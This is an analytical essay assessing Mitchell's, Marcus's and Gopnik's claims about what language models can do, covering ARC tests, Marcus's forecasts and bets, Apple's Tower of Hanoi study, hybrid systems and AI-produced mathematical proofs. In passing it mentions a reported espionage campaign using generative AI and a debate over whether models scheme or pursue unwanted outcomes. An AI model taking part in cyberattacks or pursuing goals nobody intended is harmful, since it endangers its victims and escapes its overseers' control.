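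A stricter test also needs a human score, and preferably a passing mark set in advance. Mitchell's record on this is mixed. She asked for tests of robustness in 2022, and ConceptARC appeared when models were still failing at it, so she did not invent the demand to explain away their later success. She has also published results that make models look better than their scores do, as with the pictures. *PotARCin* is harder to defend as a comparison with people, because it made the test harder after models had nearly mastered the original and did not establish how many people could pass the new version. It is still useful for finding where models are unreliable.

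How much the rule matters also depends on why someone is asking. Shortcuts tend to fail without warning, which is a good reason to worry about them when deciding whether to trust a model with unfamiliar medical cases. They are less of a reason to think a model can't do damage. If a model can find a weakness in a bank's software, the bank is at risk even if the model didn't find it the way a person would.

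### Mitchell's view in March 2026

In an interview with the writer Benjamin Riley, Mitchell said that making sense of the world and coping with novelty require something like a "world model", or a collection of them, and that analogy is very much part of this. She did not think large language models had that capacity yet. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, also mentions an AI test that they both used to like and now have mixed feelings about. His introduction does not name the test, but it is probably ARC. Doubts about ARC would be understandable, because her group had by then found that models could score well on such puzzles for the wrong reasons, and could also score badly despite identifying the right idea.

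Her call for better tests has held up better than her judgment about world models. That judgment was reasonable that month, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra was building working models of unfamiliar games and learning them in fewer moves than most people. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that such systems cannot build world models, though it does not show that GPT-6 Astra could do the same in a hospital or a kitchen.

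Mitchell is less committed than Gopnik on several other points. She is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thinks a body makes learning more efficient. She also doubts that individual people are very general thinkers. She attributes much of human generality to living among others, a view close to Gopnik's emphasis on culture.

Mitchell, who had taken the sceptical side in the 2023 debate over extinction risk, was firmer in objecting to prominent people who call AI systems sentient, devious or scheming. She said that politicians were starting to believe them and make policy accordingly. Her experiments do little to support or undermine this complaint, because they test whether a model has grasped a rule, and a system that relies on shortcuts could still pursue an outcome that nobody wanted.

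## Gary Marcus's forecasts and bets about the limits of language models

Marcus mostly predicts what models will fail to do, whereas Mitchell tests existing models. He has published several lists of forecasts and agreed to a bet with written terms, so his judgment is easier to check against events than Mitchell's or Gopnik's. His forecasts rest on his theory that neural networks generalise well near their training examples but poorly beyond them, because they do not bind variables to values as symbolic rules do.

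### Copying a binary number

Marcus explains binding with school algebra in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a person binds y to 12 and gets x = 14. The same rule works for any other number, even one very different from the textbook examples.

Marcus's best-known example, from a 1998 article and his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, is the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input. A network learns to copy binary numbers by training only on even ones, which all end in 0, and is then tested on an odd number.

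| Stage | Input | Correct copy | Network's typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| Training | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
| Test | 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The simplest such network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a weight wᵢⱼ on the connection from input i to output j. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant bⱼ, then squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. After every example, training changes each weight by

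Δwᵢⱼ = η(tⱼ − yⱼ)xᵢ

where tⱼ is the correct digit, yⱼ is the network's output and η sets the size of the step. The last input digit, x₄, is 0 in every training example, so the weights on its connections never change. The correct last digit is also always 0, so training lowers b₄ until the last output unit gives 0 regardless of the input. What the network has learned about copying the first three digits is stored in other weights, and nothing carries it over to the fourth. An extra layer in the middle does not solve the problem, because the last output unit has still only ever learned to give 0.

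The rules "copy the first three digits and write 0" and "copy the number" fit the training examples equally well, so the network has not made a logical mistake. Marcus claims that people choose the second rule and these networks do not. He and his colleagues found in 1999 that even seven-month-old babies pick up such abstract patterns. After hearing strings such as "ga ti ga" for two minutes, the babies paid attention longer to "wo fe fe", which has a different pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which has the same one. All the test syllables were new, so the babies could not have relied on familiar sounds.

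### What later networks did with the problem

The argument depends on each position having its own weights. A transformer, the kind of network inside today's language models, uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying at one position applies at all the others. It can also retrieve information from earlier in the text. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described small circuits, which they named induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These circuits work even on random sequences, which is close to binding a variable, and they develop during training without anyone designing them.

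Modern models therefore copy 1111 without trouble, but they have shown related weaknesses. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings that GPT-3 models could not repeat when asked, including a Reddit user's name. The models probably failed on the name because it had its own token but hardly ever appeared in the training text, which makes it much like the digit that was always 0. Razeghi and colleagues, whom Marcus cites in the Nautilus essay, found that models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text.

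The theory thus describes a real tendency, but it poorly predicted how far networks could go. It is also hard to refute, because Marcus directed his 1998 argument at networks meant to replace symbols, not at networks that implement them. If a transformer learns to bind variables, he can say it has learned to manipulate symbols. That reply would preserve his account of the mind, but not his expectation that designers would have to build the symbols in.

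### Predictions of a wall

In a 2018 appraisal of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, Marcus wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. He made the case again in the Nautilus essay in March 2022. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. He also cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a program built only from symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

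Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). That was part of it, but he also wrote that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits. GPT-4 came out a year after the essay and was much better than GPT-3.

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, posted on Christmas Day 2022, Marcus guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and made seven "dark predictions" about the model's faults. He later reissued them in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, mostly by replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5". *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI* sorts its forecasts into high, medium and low confidence. He published a shorter list for 2026 a year later.

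The table lists the forecasts from these essays and bets that are most relevant to what language models can do and whether they make money. "Unclear" means the wording or the evidence does not allow a verdict, and "open" means the deadline has not passed.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning is perhaps "already approaching a point of diminishing returns" | Models improved greatly over the next four years | Miss |
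| March 2022 | Progress will very likely need symbols as well as networks | Depends on what counts as a hybrid | Unclear |
| June 2022 | No AGI by 2029 | Three years left | Open |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will make "shake-your-head stupid errors" | It did | Hit |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will reason unreliably and not give reliable medical advice | Both were true of GPT-4 | Hit |
| December 2022 | GPT-4's hallucinations will be "common, and easily induced" | They were | Hit |
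| December 2022 | Other programs will not be able to rely on GPT-4's output | Developers connected it to many programs, with frequent errors | Unclear |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will not be AGI | It was not | Hit |
| December 2022 | Alignment with human values will remain unsolved | It did | Hit |
| December 2022 | Language models will be only part of an eventual AGI | No agreed AGI to examine | Open |
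| April 2024 | No AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | None appeared | Hit |
| July 2024 | Generative AI "will soon flame out" | Use and investment grew for two more years | Miss |
| New Year 2025 | No system will solve more than four of the ten Brundage tasks in 2025 | Marcus counted four at most, perhaps none | Hit |
| New Year 2025 | Profits from models will be "modest or nonexistent" | Most developers lost money | Hit |
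| New Year 2025 | Hallucinations and reasoning errors will continue | They did | Hit |
| New Year 2025 | AI agents will be "far from reliable", except perhaps in narrow uses | True of most work outside programming | Hit |
| New Year 2025 | AI will replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025 | It did | Hit |
| New Year 2025 | No company will gain a lasting technical lead | Rivals in the US and China stayed close | Hit |
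| New Year 2025 | Valuations of AI companies could start to fall in 2025 | They rose | Miss |
| New Year 2025 | Hybrid AI will become "much more prominent" | Depends on what counts as a hybrid | Unclear |
| New Year 2025 | Generative AI may play an important part in a large cyberattack | Anthropic reported such an espionage campaign in November 2025 | Hit |
| New Year 2025 | There may be no "GPT-5 level" leap in 2025 | GPT-5 disappointed many, but other models advanced | Unclear |
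| December 2024 | Fewer than eight Brundage tasks will be feasible by the end of 2027 | A year left | Open |
| End of 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | A year left | Open |
| End of 2025 | 2025 will be known as the year of the "peak bubble" | AI shares fell widely only in late 2026 | Unclear |

This gives 13 hits, three misses, five unclear items and four open ones. Marcus scores himself more generously. He counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct, although that list also includes easier questions, such as whether copyright lawsuits would continue.

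### Lasting faults and a late crash

In all three misses, Marcus predicted that progress or investment was about to falter. In most of the hits, he predicted that an already obvious fault would persist in the next model or the next year. Many of these predictions set no threshold. For example, the forecast that hallucinations would still "haunt" generative AI would count as correct even if they became ten times rarer.

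Even so, Marcus's correct forecasts deserve some credit, because prominent people were predicting the opposite. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. Marcus was right that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs. He was also right to doubt claims that AI agents would transform office work in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Newport makes an exception for programming, where tools such as Claude Code worked. Marcus did allow for "very narrow use cases", but programming is a large industry and the one that builds AI.

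Marcus suggested, with low confidence, that new models might be very good at tasks for which developers could produce high-quality synthetic data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at others. This forecast now looks perceptive. He correctly predicted where progress would be fastest, as mathematics and programming show, though he underestimated the improvement in other fields.

Marcus's forecasts have been least reliable about investment. In his New Year 2025 list, he conceded that he was "flat out wrong about investors", since he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. By then Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had lost 29% of its market value in six months. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble seemed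 to have burst. Nvidia's fall was steep enough that President Trump stepped in to have its chief executive reinstated, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

Marcus had a good argument about the AI business. He had warned since 2023 that companies using similar methods and data would undercut one another on price, and profits did remain scarce. But investors can lose money on a technology that works. The British railway boom of the 1840s ruined many shareholders but left behind a railway network. A crash in AI shares would support his view of the companies' finances, but it would be very weak evidence about whether neural networks can generalise.

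### The bets with Musk and Brundage

In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged him to bet on it. The proposed terms listed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Musk would win if AI passed three. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet, and *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* describes how an investor raised the stake to $10 million. Marcus later noted that Musk had not accepted. Musk's guess was wrong, so Marcus would have won the second bet.

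Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet, on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can perform eight of them by then:

1. understand a new film well enough to follow its plot twists and "know when to laugh"
2. do much the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations
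4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
7. write Pulitzer-caliber books
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays
9. make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries"
10. convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

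Tasks seven to nine allow "little or no human involvement". A panel will decide what is feasible at modest cost, defined as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The systems can be somewhat tailored to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, while Brundage gives $20,000 if he loses. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident (10/11) of winning for the bet to be fair to him. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him only a 17% chance. This is probably because AI can fail at most two of the listed tasks, so Brundage cannot win unless it also manages at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries.

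The tenth task now seems the most achievable. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models produced a proof in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The task in the bet is slightly different because it requires converting published proofs from 20 papers in different areas with no failures, but a system that can write such a proof should be well placed to translate one. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's small games suggest that the fourth task is also becoming achievable.

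The ninth task is more doubtful under the terms of the bet. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. The judges would have to decide whether this counts as more than a little human involvement. The sixth task may be harder than it looks, because few human programmers reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug.

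Marcus deserves credit for committing to tasks that other people can judge. But the bet reduces a detailed result to a win or loss. If AI completed seven of the ten tasks, Marcus would win, yet this would be poor evidence that language models had been close to their limit in 2022.

### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. Marcus promoted the paper in a post titled *A knockout blow for LLMs?* He had already cited an earlier Apple paper as support for his theory.

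In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The solver can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

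Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, was almost perfect with five disks, but its accuracy fell steeply at around eight and reached zero for larger stacks. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini also collapsed as the puzzles grew. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, and reasoning models did better only at medium difficulty. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference.

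Marcus's theory gives a natural explanation. A system that has grasped the procedure should be able to apply it to ten disks as well as to five, as an ordinary computer program easily does.

Alex Lawsen replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the longest Tower of Hanoi answers exceeded the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote it correctly.

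If each move takes about ten tokens and the model writes every move twice, once while reasoning and once in its answer, eight disks need about 5,100 tokens and ten need about 20,500, both well within the output limit of 64,000. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves and would need about 655,000 tokens. The limit therefore prevents the model from writing out solutions to the largest puzzles, but it does not explain the failures at eight disks, as Marcus also pointed out.

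Occasional errors may explain more of the fall in accuracy. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would solve the puzzle with eight disks about 77% of the time and with ten disks only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, it would solve eight disks 8% of the time. A steep fall in accuracy is therefore compatible with a model that has learned the procedure but occasionally loses its place, as a person might after 200 moves. Occasional errors don't explain why the models cut their reasoning short.

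*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests and attributed the failures partly to the models and partly to the test design. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages, but they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when every puzzle was solvable. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues had a small OpenAI model solve the Tower of Hanoi for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The model relied on software that asked for one move at a time, supplied the strategy and the current position, and took a vote among several answers.

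The Apple study showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long procedures. This was a real limitation, but not decisive evidence against language models. The broader question is still in dispute. A year later, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled."

### Claude Code and the hybrid defence

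Marcus does not think the progress since 2022 counts against him. He argues that AI systems improved because developers added the symbolic parts he had asked for. He did argue for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods in the Nautilus essay, and he counted AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as one because it combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he applied the argument to models that run computer code while they work. Researchers call such hybrids "neurosymbolic", and Belle and Marcus make the academic case for them in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

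Marcus's favourite example is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic exposed the tool's code by accidentally including a debugging file in a routine update. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line file that matches patterns by fixed rules, and concluded that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM". Marcus (2026) later called its success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

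He is right that such additions help, and that some of his opponents doubted it. Hinton had told European Union leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake". In Webb and colleagues' letter-string study, GPT-4 did significantly better when it could run programs to count positions. The Riemann proof is a much larger example of the benefit. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years.

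But Marcus originally predicted something stronger. In the Nautilus essay, he expected deep learning to be "only a tiny part of what we need to build". In the GPT-4 essay, he said that trustworthy AI would need new designs with "explicit knowledge and world models at their very core". Claude Code has a large language model at its core. The model chooses which file to open, what to fix and how to fix it, and the fixed rules mostly carry out and supervise those choices. Lean can reject bad proofs, but Alpöge and the models still had to find one that it would accept.

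The definition of a hybrid is also very broad. Every neural network runs inside conventional software, so if that were enough to make a system a hybrid, the photo-tagging app Marcus used in 2022 to illustrate the limits of deep learning would be one. A useful definition would have to specify which part does the reasoning.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds the opposite view. He argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He told *Nature*, as Scientific American reports, that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted part is "probably a mistake". Yet his essay names both search and learning as methods that benefit from more computing power, so he and Marcus can both count AlphaGo's search as a success. They disagree more clearly about mathlib, where people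 wrote the knowledge down, and about whether future systems will need many more resources like it.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The most direct test is to change the model and the surrounding software separately. If the added software explains most of the progress, an old model should do nearly as well as a new one when both have the same tools. If better models explain it, a new model should do well even with very simple tools.

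ARC Prize's games allow a rough comparison between the gains from a better model and the gains from added software. Under the official rules, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra raised the score by about 55 percentage points. Adding software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves then raised it by another 37.

Programming gives a similar result. In 2025 the SWE-bench team, which runs a test based on real software bugs, published an agent of about 100 lines that does little more than let a model type commands into a terminal. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65% of the bugs in the standard version of the test, while Anthropic had reported 73% for the same model using Anthropic's own software. Most of the ability evidently did not come from hundreds of thousands of lines of added code. But the terminal is itself a symbolic tool, so the result does not show that a network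 could fix the bugs without tools.

Tools can also become less necessary as models improve. By xAI's figures, Grok 4 scored about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, without tools and about 39% with them. Four months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools. If this happens repeatedly, it favours the view that scaling and better training account for most of the improvement. Marcus's reading would gain support if scores without tools levelled off while scores with them kept rising.

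The best recent evidence for hybrids comes from a much smaller system. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone. Symbolic methods can evidently save a great deal of computing. They do not appear to be necessary in this particular form, since Claude Opus 5 scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2, though with far more computing power than the contest allows.

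Training complicates all of these comparisons. A model that uses no tools during a test may have learned from millions of answers approved by an automatic checker, which is a symbolic program. Marcus can count this as a hybrid method, while Sutton can count it as learning on a larger scale. Testing models on tasks that have no automatic checker, such as negotiating a contract or planning the care of a patient with several illnesses, would help to decide between them. If training on checkable problems brings large improvements there too, the checker was mainly a source of practice, and the network learned something general. If the improvements stay within mathematics and programming, Marcus will have been right about the limit, although he expected it to take effect much sooner.

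After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, asked whether the model had written each proof in one attempt, with the proof checker Lean verifying it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. He also asked how often the model failed. He thought the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean with no wider application. OpenAI could test this by running the same model on the same problems without Lean and publishing both success rates.

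## Mathematical proofs by AI and the claim that models only imitate

The economist Tyler Cowen asked Gopnik whether a model that proves a new theorem is still only passing on what people already know. He was interviewing her for the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* on 30 October 2025. His question was more basic than the one Marcus asked a year later about how OpenAI's model had used Lean.

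### Gopnik's answer to Cowen

Gopnik had just described generative AI as a summary of what people on the internet have said. Cowen objected that her *Science* article did not consider reasoning models, which could already prove some theorems and were making small discoveries that nobody had put online. (The article mentions such models only in passing.) Gopnik replied that reasoning models work like all the others. The internet contains many records of people solving mathematical problems step by step, she said, so a model can find a statistical pattern in the steps and reproduce it on another problem. She compared this to a child in a multiplication class who has learned the formula.

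Gopnik's answer relies on a very broad idea of imitation. A library holds particular facts and arguments, but a pattern of reasoning that works on new problems can lead to conclusions found in no library. She could therefore be right about how the models work even if the novelty claim is false.

She also argued that reasoning models hallucinate because their training aims at answers people will like rather than the truth. This describes training on human ratings but leaves out training with automatic checks, which developers were already using.

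Cowen then said that a model would beat most economists at a problem he had just made up. Gopnik asked whether it would have a new insight about economics or just use the apparatus economists already have. She said she would be impressed if models were "designing experiments" that revealed something about the world that the people around them did not know. Cowen thought models already did this in biology. Gopnik did not take up the example, but said that nobody yet knew how things would turn out.

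This gives two standards: a new insight and a revealing experiment. Mathematics can test only the first, and did so thoroughly the following year.

### What the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture says

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers much faster than an ordinary computer can by any known method. His algorithm exploits a repeating pattern in the problem, and most other dramatic quantum speedups also need a rare pattern of some kind. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could keep such an advantage without one. Specifically, they asked whether it could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer reads of the string than an ordinary computer needs.

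They suspected that it could not, and reduced the question to one about polynomials. After a quantum computer makes T reads, its probability of outputting yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string. The polynomial has degree at most 2T and always lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one if it can estimate this polynomial from a small number of bits.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to switches. In its example there are four switches, each 0 or 1, and the dial shows

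f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a switch is the change in the dial when somebody flips it, squared and averaged over all 16 settings.

| Switch | Change when flipped | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 if switch 2 is on, otherwise 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.2 if switch 1 is on, otherwise 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An ordinary computer should read switch 4 first. Before that, the dial could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If switch 4 is on, the dial must be between 0.6 and 0.9.

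Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that a low-degree polynomial always has an influential switch like this, unless its value hardly varies. This is not obvious, because influence can be spread very thinly. In a majority vote among 10,001 switches, each has an influence of at most about 0.01, and the figure falls as the number of switches grows. But a majority vote is a polynomial of high degree, so it is not a counterexample to the conjecture.

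In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) shows that some switch always has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷, where v is the variance of the polynomial and d is its degree. Doubling the degree divides this guarantee by 128, however many switches there are. Earlier guarantees for polynomials in general shrank exponentially as the degree rose. An ordinary computer can now read the most influential bit, recalculate the influence of the remaining bits, and repeat until the polynomial is almost constant. For most strings this works with a manageable number of reads. At a fixed accuracy, doubling the quantum computer's reads multiplies Turturean's limit on the ordinary computer's reads by 256, so the limit grows quickly but not exponentially.

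The proof does not affect Shor's algorithm. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it rules out a kind of speedup that most experts already thought did not exist.

### Three days to a proof

David Turturean works at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI). He chose the problem and built a harness, which is software that runs many copies of a model and passes work between them. He used a model that Anthropic has not released. Some copies searched for existing ideas, while others proposed new ones, tested them or supervised the work. Turturean's paper credits its mathematical statements to AI models.

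Before proposing any of the paper's main results, the copies had found in the literature an inequality by David Reimer and a related one by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth. They set themselves the goal of proving a version of these for fractional certificates. An ordinary certificate is a set of bits that settles the answer, whatever the other bits are. If the question is whether any switch is on, one switch that is on is a certificate. A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight, so that changing the answer requires flipping bits whose weights add up to at least 1. Its size is the sum of the weights.

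The system had a complete proof on the third day, with an exponent of 22. PSI then asked the copies to use the intermediate results to try other open problems. The copies also improved the original theorem, lowering the exponent to 11 and then to 7. Lean accepted all three versions. Another copy of the model wrote the first draft of the paper, which Turturean edited.

Once Lean has accepted a proof, the main remaining risk is a mistake in translating the conjecture into Lean, which human readers can check. Within days of PSI's announcement, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) published a simplified version of the argument in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. They had worked on the conjecture themselves, and they used Anthropic's public models to help prepare their version. Aaronson did not yet understand the proof when he wrote about it, but he believed it because of the Lean certificate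 and because other experts had understood it.

### Where the ideas came from

Turturean calls the proof elementary and names five earlier lines of work that inspired its steps. Agarwal and Ben-David had already supplied an important ingredient by showing that bounded polynomials of low degree have small fractional certificates. In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed using such certificates to prove the conjecture.

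Their plan relied on an inequality that they had not proved, and Turturean's paper shows that it is false. Suppose there are 1,024 groups of ten switches, and the answer is yes if all the switches in at least one group are on. Ten switches are then enough to certify a yes. The inequality implied that some switch must have a fairly large influence when so few are needed to certify a yes, but here every switch has an influence below 0.001. Adding one switch to each group and doubling the number of groups roughly halves that influence, while the number of switches needed to certify a yes only grows from ten to eleven.

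The inequality in the new proof also counts the switches needed to certify a no, which in this example means one off switch from each of the 1,024 groups. A version that counts both kinds of certificate, but uses the largest ones, follows from a 2005 result. Blanc and colleagues say that the new part is the use of averages, which the argument needs because some inputs have extremely large certificates that would ruin a worst-case bound. As far as they know, nobody had proved the inequality even for ordinary certificates.

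Proving it required a way of pairing up inputs that satisfied several conditions at once. The natural approach is to find a pairing that satisfies some of the conditions and then repair it, but this does not always work. The model's proof instead adds up all the possible pairings, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, so that many cancel out and any kind that survives can be repaired. Blanc and colleagues call the signed sum "the magical step". They connect it to Reimer's work, but say the method is entirely different from any proof they know of the classical inequality that the new result strengthens.

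This looks like good, ordinary research. The models read the literature, adopted a promising goal, replaced a false step in someone else's plan with a true one, and proved an inequality that other people can use. Aaronson thinks human researchers would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. That makes the proof less astonishing, but someone else would eventually have made most human discoveries too. The result was not in the training text, and experts did not find it routine, so it counts against the novelty claim.

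### Problems where experts did not know the answer

Most experts expected the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture to be true, so a sceptic could say that the model only had to justify what people already believed. That objection does not apply to matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and since the late 1960s researchers have been trying to find the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. OpenAI proved in the autumn of 2026 that it is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls often hearing colleagues over the decades express extreme confidence that the answer was 2. A model that only repeated what experts tend to say would have given the wrong answer.

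Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that most researchers would not have bet either way on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture before OpenAI showed in November that it is false. The conjecture comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory with limited labour and materials. The limits define a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, and the commonly used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture says that a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners.

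The disproof has little practical importance. The number of dimensions in the smallest example is a 1 followed by 10¹⁹ zeros, and real simplex programs use tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover. OpenAI's other result on linear programming, released the same day, is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. According to Huiberts, the two results address the two big open problems in optimization.

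Many capable people had access to the literature on the Hirsch problem. In 2010 the mathematician Gil Kalai started a Polymath project on the problem, an open online collaboration among mathematicians. He ran another on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns in large collections of sets. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI resolved both problems on 24 November. If the answers had been easy to assemble from published work, these groups would probably have found them.

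OpenAI had already released 372 results in October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of that release, lists methods that use fewer than n log n steps to multiply whole numbers and to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that n log n was the limit for multiplication. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Aaronson describes it as a proof of the generalized version, which covers a larger family of functions.

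### Whether the proofs only recombine known methods

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof used methods that people had invented, and most of the models' other proofs probably did too. A defender of the novelty claim can point this out, but nearly every proof by a mathematician also uses such methods. Turturean's list of influences would look normal in any paper in the field. If recombination includes finding a false step in an expert's plan and proving a new inequality to replace it, then the word no longer distinguishes what models do from what researchers do.

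It would be more interesting to claim that AI proofs only recombine known methods in routine ways. Experts are the best judges of that, but they can't always tell yet. When OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the solutions to hard problems, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reaction, that the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that it mentioned a lot of previous work without explaining its relevance. If the reader best qualified to judge a proof finds it bizarre, it is unlikely to be a routine application of known methods, although a bad explanation can make a simple idea look strange.

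Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss each achievement and name another that would change their minds. The complaint is unfair to Gopnik, who named her experimental standard before the 2026 results. It would be fair to anyone who now stretches "recombination" to cover all of these proofs, because then no mathematical result could count against the claim that models only imitate.

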